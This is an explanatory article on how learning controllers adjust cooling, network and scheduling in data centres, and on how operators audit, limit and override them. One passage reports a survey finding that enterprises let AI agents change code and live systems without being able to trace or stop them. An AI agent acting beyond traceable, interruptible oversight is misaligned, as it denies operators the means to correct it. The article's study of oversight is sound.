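# Auditability and oversight of self-optimising control systems in data centres

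## What is a self-optimising control system, and what does it change in a data centre?

A self-optimising control system is software that repeatedly changes the settings of equipment or services to pursue a goal, such as lower energy use, without a person choosing each change. Data centres rely on such software to cool servers, route network traffic and assign computing jobs to machines. Some of these systems, called learning controllers, also revise their own decision rules as they gather data, which can make their actions harder to explain. In a conventional plant, an engineer who wants to know why a pump sped up can look up the rule responsible and sometimes find the person who wrote it. A learning controller may have followed a rule that the software itself generated within the past day.

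### The layers that software adjusts

Almost all the electricity that servers consume turns into heat, which the cooling plant has to remove from the building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), by a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, describes a typical large cooling plant. Chilled water circulates through the building and absorbs heat from the air. A chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, moves that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release it to the atmosphere by evaporation. The paper is about commercial buildings, but many data centres use the same kind of plant, though their heat load tends to be steadier than that of a building whose occupants come and go.

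The power layer consists of the transformers, batteries, backup generators and circuits that feed the server racks. Operators find it harder to manage power, cooling and computing separately now that the densest AI servers take liquid coolant directly. NVIDIA (2026), describing its own Mission Control software, gives the example of a coolant leak, in which the computing side may have to stop jobs and isolate the affected servers while the building's control system operates valves and power circuits. Different teams have traditionally run the two sides, so the evidence of a single incident can end up in two sets of logs.

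Network settings are records rather than machinery. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of machines that can answer, so editing its records redirects traffic. According to the *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a service like its DynamoDB database maintains hundreds of thousands of these records. Automation updates them as new capacity arrives and hardware fails.

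Control systems also place computing work on machines. Cloud customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can share a physical host. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) explains how Google's scheduler, Borg, handles a request. Borg finds the hosts with enough room, scores each against several business goals and uses the scores to choose one. A poor choice can leave a host with free memory but no free processor cores, so it can't take another virtual machine. A lasting gain of one percentage point in the share of empty hosts can be worth 1% of a cluster's capacity, so engineers put considerable effort into even small improvements in placement.

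### Sensors, setpoints and feedback

Software connects to the cooling and power equipment through a building management system, the local system that reads sensors and sends commands to equipment. Many of those commands are setpoints, or target values that equipment tries to hold, such as a water temperature. A room thermostat works the same way. A person sets the desired temperature, a sensor measures the actual one, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the room closer to the target. Kubernetes' *Controllers*, part of the documentation for a widely used program that manages computing work, uses the thermostat as its introductory example.

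Industrial plant usually needs something smoother than on and off. The standard device is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, still the most widely adopted type in industry according to Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*. If *e*(*t*) is the gap between the setpoint and the measurement at time *t*, the controller's output is

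$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Suppose the output is the opening of a radiator valve. The proportional term opens the valve wider the further the room is below its target temperature. On its own, it tends to leave the room slightly too cold, because a small gap produces only a small opening. The integral term adds up the gap over time and opens the valve further until the gap closes. The derivative term eases the valve back when the room is warming quickly, which limits overshoot. An engineer chooses the three constants when tuning the loop, and they stay fixed until someone retunes it.

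In most chiller plants, PID controllers hold setpoints that are determined by the sequence of operations, a fixed set of human-written rules that also governs when each machine runs. For example, a rule might start another chiller once the running one has been near capacity for 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues explain that these rules seldom come close to the best possible efficiency because there are too many combinations of setpoints to work through by hand, the best combination changes with weather and load, and the plant itself changes as its equipment ages.

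Learning software can enter this arrangement at several points. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish software that tunes the constants of an existing PID loop, software that replaces the loop, and software that sits above the loop and supplies setpoints. They also identify hybrids with model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the plant to forecast and plan ahead. The pipes and valves are the same in every case, but an inspector would have to read different kinds of output. A controller that supplies setpoints issues a fairly small number of readable instructions, such as "chilled water at 7 °C", whereas one that replaces the loop issues a stream of valve positions that mean little individually.

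### Fixed rules, recomputed plans and learning

Much of the automation in a data centre follows fixed rules, even when its behaviour looks complex. NVIDIA's leak responses follow policies that staff configure in advance, based on where the leak is and how many devices it affects. Kubernetes runs many small loops, each comparing a desired state with the current one and acting on the difference. These loops do not learn from experience, even though the cluster they manage may never reach a stable state.

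Other systems, such as the DNS automation at AWS, use fixed logic to produce a whole new plan at intervals. The DNS Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, and periodically produces a plan that lists the load balancers for each address and the weight each should carry. Separate components, the DNS Enactors, apply the plan. Plans change as conditions change, but the same version of the Planner should in principle produce the same plan from the same inputs. Despite this consistency, a timing fault between two Enactors set off a major outage in October 2025.

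A learning controller changes its own control rules. Luo and colleagues built one that takes in 50 measurements every five minutes and chooses values for 12 settings, some of which turn a machine on or off. It retrains its predictive model every day on all the data collected so far, so its rules change slightly from day to day. In live trials, it used about 9% less energy than Trane's conventional control at a university and about 13% less in a mixed-use commercial building. Neither site was a data centre, but the algorithm resembles one that Google has used to cool its data centres.

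A system can update its predictions without learning. LAVA, the Google system that Ling and colleagues describe, predicts how long a virtual machine will keep running so that the scheduler can place it well. In one of their examples, a newly started machine has an expected life of 0.2 days, a machine that has already run for a day can expect four more, and one that has run for a week can expect ten more. The same model produces all three predictions. It changes only when Google retrains it on recent data, and Google tests and releases the new version together with a new version of Borg. Retraining that waits for a software release gives people a natural point at which to inspect the result, while daily retraining leaves very little time for inspection.

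It is hard to establish how many learning controllers run in real data centres. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 studies of control methods, of which 18 relied only on simulation or recorded traces and three reported results from a production facility. They worked from abstracts and caution that industrial results often go unpublished, so their count is a better guide to the literature than to the industry. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites one production case, for which Zhan and colleagues (2025) reported energy savings of 14–21%.

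Uptime Institute (2026), which certifies data centres, surveyed more than 800 owners and operators and found that they most trust lower-risk uses such as sensor analytics and predictive maintenance, rather than autonomous control. In its predictions for 2026, it nonetheless expected reinforcement learning, which many learning controllers use, to move gradually from pilots into daily operations, with humans in the loop for now.

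AI agents, systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, can fall into more than one of these categories. An operator can ask an agent to diagnose a fault, edit a configuration and restart a service, and the agent may take different steps when given the same request again. Wagner (2026), in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments*, reports a survey by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which found that enterprises let agents change code and live systems but cannot trace those agents or stop them quickly. The firm has a commercial interest in the finding, and the survey concerns enterprise computing in general. There is even less evidence for cooling plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, tests agents and learning controllers in simulation.

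An agent can also write the rule that another system follows. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that found a new scheduling rule for Borg. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year and was recovering on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule is ordinary code that an engineer can read and debug, so although an AI system produced it, it is easier to inspect than a neural network that people trained. It also does not change itself while running.

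### Changes to the infrastructure and changes to the controller

Such software can change the data centre's infrastructure, and the controller itself can also change. An infrastructure change alters the plant or the service, for example by adjusting a chilled-water setpoint, rewriting a DNS record or moving a virtual machine to a different host. A controller change can involve new model weights (the numbers that a neural network learns), new training data or new limits on what the controller may do.

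Gheibi and Weyns (2022), in *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, build the same separation into a software architecture. A managed system does the useful work, a managing system monitors and adjusts it, and a learning loop above both detects shifts in the data and updates the managing system's models. One of their two test cases is a network of 15 battery-powered sensors. Every eight minutes, the managing system evaluates 216 combinations of radio power and message routing and decides whether to switch. If nearby construction starts to disrupt the radio links, the managing system's predictions become less accurate, and the learning loop has to update the model behind them. The program code stays the same throughout, so an inventory of software versions would show no change even though the system had begun to make different choices.

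The two kinds of change also differ greatly in number and scope. A controller that runs every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each decision covers 12 settings, that is as many as 3,456 values a day, and one overnight retraining affects them all. If the water runs warmer on Wednesday than it did on Tuesday in the same weather, the cause may be a different sensor reading or a changed model, and nobody can tell which without a record of both. A change of limits is even easier to overlook, because the plant may behave exactly as before until conditions push it into the newly permitted range.

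Building management systems have long kept records, but often of what people did. Trane's *User Change Log*, a typical example, lists the changes users have made to chiller plant, schedules and individual points, with the user's name, the item affected and the time. When a controller writes a setpoint, no human user has made the change. If the controller works through a user account, the log may show the account and the new value, but not which version of the model produced it. Retraining the model on a remote server changes no item in the building, so the log has no entry for it.

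Johnson Controls' *Audit Trails (Transaction Data Management)* (2025) describes an audit trail that records user actions and also some system activity, such as restart settings and internal security changes. Chipkin's *What the Audit Log Object Is* explains a broader mechanism in the 2024 edition of BACnet, a standard language for building equipment. It can log operations on a device with a timestamp and merge the sender's and receiver's accounts of each operation into one record. Such a log could capture the setpoints that software writes, but it would not record new model weights, because retraining a model elsewhere is not an operation on a building device.

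### Auditability and oversight

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. It depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. They distinguish it from transparency, which means that information about a system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how the system works. In practice, a control system is auditable if somebody can reconstruct afterwards what changed and on what basis, and check it against a standard. A neural network whose weights mean nothing to a human reader can therefore be auditable if the operator has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, while even a readable rule can fail if nobody saved the data it acted on.

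Oversight concerns what people do while a system is in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it. Those people need enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough control to act on it. If an organisation gives them the responsibility without the means, the result is an illusion of control. Oversight can work at different speeds and apply to either of the two kinds of change. A shift engineer who overrides a bad setpoint exercises what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, directed at the infrastructure. A team that studies weeks of results and decides to retrain the model exercises systemic oversight, directed at the controller. Gaube and colleagues also describe a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts.

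A system can have auditability without oversight, or the reverse. Suppose a cooling controller lets the water grow too warm overnight. At one site, the operator has archived every reading, command and model version, so an auditor can later reconstruct the whole episode, but the night shift has no authority to switch the controller off. At another site, an experienced engineer sees the temperature climbing and returns the plant to its sequence of operations within a minute, and the servers come to no harm. The next retraining then overwrites the model, and the fixed-size log discards its oldest entries. The engineer can no longer establish whether the fault lay in a sensor, the model or the limits, or whether it will happen again.

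## How does a learning controller choose its settings and change over time?

Tracing a warm night back to a sensor, a model or a limit requires some knowledge of how the controller turns readings into commands. The most fully documented controller of this kind is BCOOLER, which Luo and colleagues ran for about three months at each of two commercial sites. Its core resembles Google's data centre algorithm, with additions to coordinate several chillers and handle less steady cooling demand.

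*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), Google's own account of its data centre system, describes the same steps. Every five minutes, software reads thousands of sensors, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the actions that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits. The account gives no formulas, so the BCOOLER paper is a better source for the details.

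### The goal and its two kinds of limit

BCOOLER uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software learns from the results of its actions which ones earn a higher reward. The designers define the reward. Here it is the energy that the plant uses in five minutes with a minus sign in front, so less energy means more reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and Luo and colleagues define the controller's task as finding the best policy π:

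$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

The policy should maximise the expected total of rewards *r* up to a time horizon *T*. It must keep every action *a* between the bounds *x* and *y*, and some function of the future sensor readings *s*, such as their maximum, at or below a limit *u*. The discount factor γ would make later rewards count for less, but BCOOLER in effect sets it to 1 and counts rewards only up to a fixed horizon, partly because facility managers find a horizon easier to understand than discounting.

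The first inequality is an action constraint, a limit on the controller's commands. For example, a chiller's setpoint may not exceed 42°F. The software can guarantee this by never issuing a higher value. The second is an observation constraint, a limit on later sensor readings, such as a water temperature that must stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. No command can guarantee that, because the temperature also depends on the weather and the heat load. The controller has to predict the readings and avoid actions that would probably break the limit. Luo and colleagues accepted a small amount of violation, and they designed BCOOLER to respect these limits only to the extent that its predictions are correct.

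The type of constraint breached helps investigators identify the cause. If the controller commands a value outside an action constraint, the software has a bug. If a sensor reading crosses an observation constraint, every component may have worked as designed and the prediction may have been wrong.

### One five-minute cycle

The cycle begins with 50 readings, which the engineers selected from 176 available. The software fills short gaps in a sensor's data with an earlier measurement, so a decision can be based partly on slightly old data. The controller then has about a minute to produce its commands while the readings are still fresh.

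The controller first generates candidates, each a complete set of values for the 12 settings. At one site, the settings included three chiller temperatures between 40 and 52°F, a condenser water flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons per minute, and the numbers of pumps and cooling towers to run. Even a coarse grid, with four values for each continuous setting, would give about 10 million combinations. The software applies the action constraints while building the combinations, which leaves about 100,000. It draws the continuous values at random, mostly close to the current setting, and randomly removes candidates if the list is still too long. Two runs on identical readings can therefore consider different candidates.

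BCOOLER is partly a fixed-rule system. The team wrote rules to choose how many chillers run and left the other settings to the learned part of the controller. A chiller may not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so choosing the number well requires looking much further ahead than the other settings do.

Ten neural networks then evaluate every candidate. Each network takes the 50 readings and the 12 proposed settings as inputs and produces 25 predictions. One is the average power that the plant will draw over the next 15 minutes. Each of the other 24 is the highest or lowest value that a constrained reading will reach in that time. The networks have the same structure, but each starts from different random weights and processes the training data in a different order, so their predictions differ somewhat. The controller uses the mean of the ten predictions, μ, as its estimate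 and their standard deviation, σ, as a measure of uncertainty.

A candidate *a* stays on the list only if, for every observation constraint,

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the estimate for the constrained reading, σ<sub>c</sub> is its uncertainty, and α is the weight on uncertainty, which Luo and colleagues set to 1. The more the ten predictions differ, the further inside the limit their mean has to be.

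In 95% of cycles, the controller then exploits what it has learned. It chooses the remaining candidate with the highest value of

$$-\mu_E(a) - \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$$

where μ<sub>E</sub> and σ<sub>E</sub> refer to the plant's energy use. This is the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5%, it explores, which means that it deliberately tries a less certain action in order to learn from the result. The penalty becomes a bonus, and the controller draws a candidate at random, giving better scores a higher probability:

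$$\text{score}_i = -\mu_E(a_i) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a_i), \qquad P(a_i) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,\text{score}_j}}$$

The constant β (0.01 in BCOOLER) determines how strongly the draw favours high scores. Exploration happens after the filter, so exploratory actions have to meet the same limits as any others.

The chosen settings go to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and may alter a value before it reaches the equipment. If the filter removes every candidate setting, the plant returns to its sequence of operations.

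### A worked decision

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the water temperature must not exceed 45°F, the weight on uncertainty is 1, and only three candidates remain.

| Candidate | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Temperature plus uncertainty (°F) | Power plus uncertainty (kW) | Power minus uncertainty (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 ± 10 | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 44.5 | 420 | 400 |
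| B | 395 ± 12 | 44.8 ± 0.4 | 45.2 | 407 | 383 |
| C | 402 ± 30 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | 432 | 372 |

B would use the least power, and its predicted temperature is below the limit, but adding the uncertainty raises that temperature to 45.2°F, so the filter removes B. If the controller is exploiting, it picks A, which scores 420 kW against 432 kW for C, even though C's central estimate is 8 kW lower. If it is exploring, C scores better, at 372 kW against 400 kW for A. With β at 0.01 and these scores in kilowatts, the formula gives C a 57% chance of being picked and A a 43% chance.

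If the weight on uncertainty were 0.5 instead of 1, B's temperature would come to exactly 45.0°F and pass the filter, and B would then be chosen, with 401 kW. An engineer who halved the weight would make the plant run warmer water without changing the 45°F limit.

The draw also favours better candidates only weakly. A candidate that scores 100 kW better than another is only about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn, and a real cycle may have tens of thousands of candidates, so nobody could work out the exploratory command from the sensor readings alone.

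A small σ means only that the ten networks give similar predictions. They all train on the same records, so a fault in those records can lead all ten to the same wrong answer, and the filter would then add almost no margin.

### What the networks learn from

The training data comes from the plant's own records. For each past five-minute step, the software pairs the readings and settings with what happened over the next 15 minutes. The average power in that period is the correct answer for the first prediction, and the highest or lowest sensor values are the correct answers for the rest. Training adjusts the networks' weights to reduce the squared difference between predictions and answers. A day of operation yields around 300 examples and a month around 10,000, which is a small dataset for a neural network with 62 inputs.

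Luo and colleagues also had months of records from before BCOOLER, but these were of little use because the sequence of operations always responds to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings had hardly varied. Early versions of the networks learned to predict power from conditions such as weather and load, and their predictions barely changed when the engineers altered a proposed setting. Such a model can have a low average error and still be useless for choosing between settings.

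The engineers restricted each prediction to the inputs that mattered for it, which helped, but the networks still couldn't learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. They eventually trained only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, although they had roughly ten times as much data from the old fixed rules. They suspected that these rules had always changed certain variables together, and that the networks therefore couldn't separate their effects.

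The main argument for exploration on a live plant is that a controller that always takes the action it currently rates best can end up with records as uninformative as those of the fixed rules. But if the controller explores in 5% of its 288 daily cycles, about 14 commands a day are experiments, and a shift engineer who notices an odd setting may be looking at one of them.

Some of what BCOOLER learned makes engineering sense. Running the cooling towers harder produces colder condenser water, which lets the chillers use less power. The old rules kept the condenser water setpoint constant, while BCOOLER varied it and on average chose a lower one. Gamble and Gao quote a Google operator who was amazed to see the data centre system use winter weather to produce colder water than usual. An engineer can explain both behaviours, but only after seeing them, because no one had written them down as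 rules.

### What changes without a human edit

The daily retraining has the widest effect. In the worked example, suppose one night's retraining brings the ten predictions for B closer together, so that its predicted temperature is now 44.8 ± 0.1°F. The upper end of that range is 44.9°F, so B passes the filter. It then beats A by 13 kW, and the plant receives a different command under identical conditions.

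Exploration affects individual commands, and it also affects later models because its results enter the training data. A random choice on Monday can therefore influence what the controller does for the rest of the week.

Temperature sensors also drift out of calibration over time, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues plotted such a jump for chillers at one of their sites. BCOOLER learned to compensate for one pair of sensors that disagreed, so correcting a sensor fault can disrupt a controller that has adapted to it.

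Over months to years, mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on heat exchanger surfaces and reduce a chiller's capacity. Cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Because the model trains on all the data collected since the start, some of its training examples after a cleaning will describe a dirtier machine than the one it now controls.

During the trials, engineers also relaxed constraints that had proved too tight and several times modified the software that passes BCOOLER's commands to the equipment. The controller's performance improved over the course of the trial, and Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: more training data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. Although they had built the system and had full access to its data, they could not tell how much of the improvement came from learning, because a fair test would have required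 running two versions side by side for longer than the trial allowed.

### A simpler model that learns in hours

A learning controller can use a linear model instead of a neural network. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of such a controller in a large Google data centre. On the server floor, dozens of air handling units cool hot air with chilled water and blow it back into the aisles between the racks. The controller replaced the local PID loops and set each unit's fan speed and water valve directly, whereas BCOOLER issues setpoints for other controllers to hold. Its objective was to keep the cold-aisle temperature and the difference in air pressure between hot and cold aisles near their targets, while using as little fan power and water as possible.

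The model predicts the next set of readings as a weighted sum of recent ones:

$$x[t] = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x[t-k] + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u[t-k] + C\,d[t-1]$$

The readings are *x*, the fan and valve commands are *u*, and *d* is the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water, which the controller cannot influence. *A*, *B* and *C* hold the weights. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses the last two and a half minutes of data. The real physics is not linear, but Lazic and colleagues found the approximation good enough within the floor's operating range. The linear model is also much easier to check than BCOOLER's networks, because an engineer can look up the weight that links a water valve to a nearby temperature and see whether its sign and size are plausible.

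The system started with a model that predicted no change. For three hours, it moved every fan and valve in small random steps, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. It then switched to model predictive control. Every 30 seconds, it searched for the sequence of commands that minimised its cost function over a short future period, then carried out only the first command. Although the model is readable, the commands come from an optimisation with about 1,200 variables, which no one could solve by hand.

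Lazic and colleagues also trained a model on a week of records from the PID loops, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration provided. Under comparable conditions, the cost of control was 117.9 with that model and 110.2 with the model trained on exploration. A third model learned from three hours of live control in which the controller always issued the command that looked best at the time instead of exploring, and its cost was 140.4. Each controller ran for only about a day, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern fits what the BCOOLER team found with its own historical records.

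The weighted formula that the controller minimises fell from 142.2 under the PID loops to 116.7. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* quotes this 17.9% reduction, but Lazic and colleagues say the formula does not correspond exactly to money. In dollars, the controller saved 6% with the same type of temperature target as the PID loops, and about 9% when it regulated the cold aisles directly. The PID loops were cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cool.

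This model also changes while it runs, but less regularly than BCOOLER's. It updates only when its prediction error is more than twice the usual size, so that data from long periods of steady operation do not swamp the useful data. In the peer reviews published as NIPS's *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one reviewer asked why the team had chosen that threshold. Under this rule, auditors have no daily version to archive. The model may stay the same for a long time and then change repeatedly during an unusual hour, which is likely to be the hour someone later wants to reconstruct.

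### Cooling that follows the computing load

The newest deployments are in data centres built for AI, where the cooling has to respond much faster. Phaidra (2026), a supplier whose chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote Google's 2018 account, explains why. When a large training job starts, thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. The liquid that cools them warms up slowly, so a PID loop that responds only after the temperature rises reacts three to five minutes late. The processors may then slow down to avoid overheating. Operators often keep the liquid colder than necessary as a precaution, which wastes energy.

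Phaidra's controller monitors the electrical power drawn by the server racks, which rises before the liquid warms. It uses this to adjust the setpoints of the coolant distribution unit, which supplies liquid to the racks, before the heat arrives. Engineers call this feed-forward control. The product is a learning controller and is not built on a language model, although Phaidra markets it as an AI agent. Phaidra reports that in tests with NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave on live clusters, the controller cut the response time to under 10 seconds and reduced temperature overshoot by 75–80% compared with well-tuned PID loops. In March 2026 Phaidra announced that it and CoreWeave were extending the system throughout CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

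All of these figures come from the supplier, Phaidra, and its publications differ. *Liquid Cooling Agent*, a product page, reports that temperature spikes fell from 5–6°C to about 1°C, while *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) reports a fall from 3–5°C to less than 0.5°C for a 100-megawatt cluster. Different sites and loads could explain the gap. A more basic problem is that the new controller both learns and gets an earlier signal than the PID loops, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from learning. A fixed rule that read rack power might achieve much of the same improvement, and it would be far easier to audit.

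There is some evidence that learning contributes to the controller's performance. According to Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025), the company first trained the controller in a simulation of an NVIDIA cluster, and this version already outperformed the existing controls. Phaidra reports that temperatures became steadier still after the controller had learned on the production system for several hours "without human intervention". On its product page, the company says the controller continuously adapts to workloads, site conditions and hardware drift. Phaidra does not say in its announcements how often the model changes, how much it explores or what record it keeps of either. Luo and colleagues did publish how often BCOOLER's model changes and how much it explores.

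Live learning also makes it harder to approve controllers by type. *InfraPartners and Phaidra Partner to Integrate AI Agents With Prefabricated AI Factories*, a Business Wire press release from August 2026, announces that the controller will go into data centres that a manufacturer builds largely off site, and that the software will be tested in the factory. Two units could leave the factory with identical controllers and, if both keep learning, behave differently a few months later.

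### Reinforcement learning or predictive control?

Researchers disagree on how to classify Google's data centre system. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts the BCOOLER trials as field evidence for reinforcement learning but declines to count Google's data centres until a public primary source shows that the controller there is not predictive control. Gamble and Gao never use the term reinforcement learning, and the networks they describe, which predict energy use and temperature, would be consistent with either method. Luo and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind or Google, call BCOOLER's core a reinforcement learning algorithm and say it is similar to Google's. Reinforcement learning is therefore the more probable classification, although this comparison is weaker evidence than a description of Google's system would be.

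Predictive control plans a path through successive moments, whereas BCOOLER's networks predict the overall result of an action without predicting the moments in between. The two approaches are similar over a horizon of 15 minutes, or three cycles, and Lazic and colleagues use both names for their own controller.

An auditor cannot tell from the label "predictive control" or "reinforcement learning" whether a system changes itself. Google's server-floor controller counts as predictive control, but it experimented at random and revised its model during operation, while a reinforcement learning policy can be trained once and then left alone. It is more useful to know how often the model is replaced and whether the controller explores. Gamble and Gao partly answer this for Google's data centres with a graph that shows efficiency improving as the training data grows from about 12 million examples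 in September 2017 to more than 80 million in July 2018. They attribute the improvement to the additional data, which implies that Google kept retraining the networks, but they give no schedule and do not mention exploration.

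## How is control handed to the system, and how can operators take it back?

Google gave its software control of cooling in two stages. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first, in which the system only made recommendations. Its neural networks learned from sensor records to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the whole building's energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within the building's operating limits. Google switched the recommendations on and off in a live data centre and reported that they cut cooling energy by 40%. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls this the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that savings figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what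 another site could achieve.

Staff still had to check each recommendation and carry it out. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. The operators also found that following its advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

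By August 2018 the software was controlling cooling directly in several data centres. At launch, each unit of cooling took 12% less energy than it had historically, and nine months later it took about 30% less. The 2016 test used a different comparison, so the two results do not show which arrangement saved more. Google had also limited the software to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

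### Google's eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. They explain only a few in detail, but the purpose of the others is fairly clear.

| Safeguard | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation: the software discards actions in which it has low confidence | An attractive prediction for conditions that the networks have rarely encountered |
| Two-layer verification: the cloud software checks actions against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks them against its own | A bug in the cloud software, or an instruction that does not suit the site |
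| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | A lost connection that leaves the plant following old instructions |
| Continuous monitoring of the safety constraints | An approved action that turns out badly because the prediction was wrong |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A violation that continues until somebody notices it |
| Smooth transfer during failover | A sudden jump in settings that disturbs the plant |
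| Rules and heuristics as backup | A plant with no working controller after the AI stops |
| Human override | A danger that nobody had written down as a limit |

These mechanisms depend on one another and on shared parts. The uncertainty estimate comes from the same networks whose mistakes it is supposed to reveal, and the monitoring depends on the quality of the sensors. If the backup rules are out of date, a human override may switch the plant to a poor controller.

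Google has since published some related technical work. In December 2018, Lazic and colleagues described a different controller, for the air handling units on a server floor. Luo and colleagues later compared Google's data centre system with their own BCOOLER, which had many more constraints to satisfy because it also had to choose how many chillers and pumps to run. Google does not appear to have disclosed how large a violation triggers failover, what the neutral state consists of, or how often operators have had to intervene. The public evidence therefore covers the design of the safeguards much better than their performance.

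### Degrees of delegation

TechTarget's *AI operating models* names several ways for people and software to share control of a data centre. With a human in the loop, an engineer approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the software acts within constraints while people supervise. These labels overlap, because "human-in-command", in which people set the objectives and limits, could also describe most of the other arrangements. It is more useful to ask whether the software may only advise, may act after approval, may act within limits, or may set the limits itself.

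A system that only gives advice suits sites whose operators would hesitate to trust an automatic optimiser. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues for this approach at an exascale supercomputer. It recommends building physical rules into the model so that it can never predict, for example, that a greater heat load will reduce the power needed for cooling. An engineer can check a recommendation against such a rule without understanding the rest of the model.

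A system that needs approval before it acts needs to give the approver something to judge. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba that tests candidate actions in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with live sensor data. The software moves unsafe actions to the nearest safe setting and picks the best candidate. An expert can then approve it, modify it or choose a more conservative strategy. On a real data centre cooling system, the platform cut energy use by up to 4.09% without breaching service agreements.

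The expert's review is optional in DCVerse, and many sites would have to make it optional too. When a controller acts every five minutes, approving every action is the kind of burden that Google's operators wanted to escape. Approval works better for rare and consequential actions, such as TechTarget's example of shutting down a rack of servers to save energy.

Google's 2018 system and BCOOLER both act within limits. Software that does not learn can be given the same freedom to act. For example, NVIDIA's Mission Control provides templates for automated responses to coolant leaks, which staff configure in advance for a single device, a rack, a row, a room or a whole building. A building-wide policy delegates far more control than a policy for one device, even though the software follows fixed rules in both cases.

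None of these systems has formal authority to set its own limits, but BCOOLER's daily retraining can have a similar effect because it can shrink the safety margin the controller keeps within those limits.

Operators seem to have become more cautious about delegating control. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the decline mainly to growing awareness that AI can introduce new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to understand.

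### Writing the limits

Someone has to write down the limits before software can act within them. BCOOLER needed 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, each written as an inequality. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but that listing every unacceptable situation in advance was much harder, and the managers had never needed to do it.

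Some limits were single numbers, while others changed with conditions. One ceiling on a temperature moved between two values as another quantity changed, with three degrees added and an overall cap. If that other quantity is the outdoor temperature *o*, a limit of this kind on a temperature *t* could look like this, with invented numbers in °F:

$$t \le \min\bigl(52,\; 3+\max(42,\; \min(50,\; 50-0.4\,(o-60)))\bigr)$$

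When it is 60°F outside, the inner part of the formula equals 50. Adding 3 gives 53, which the cap reduces to 52. At 70°F outside the limit is 49, and at 80°F it is 45. BCOOLER's version replaced most of these numbers with sensor readings and values that the manager may change. An auditor who wants to know whether 50°F was acceptable last Tuesday therefore needs all the readings and values from that time.

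Limits that make sense individually can also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose every running chiller needs at least 1,500 gallons of condenser water a minute, one pump can supply 2,500, and the manager has ruled out a second pump during repairs. Two chillers are running, and a rule against frequent switching prevents either from stopping yet. They need 3,000 gallons a minute, so no permitted action exists. BCOOLER sometimes had no permitted action because of such conflicts. The engineers then had to work out which constraints conflicted and ask Trane and the facility managers which ones the plant needed.

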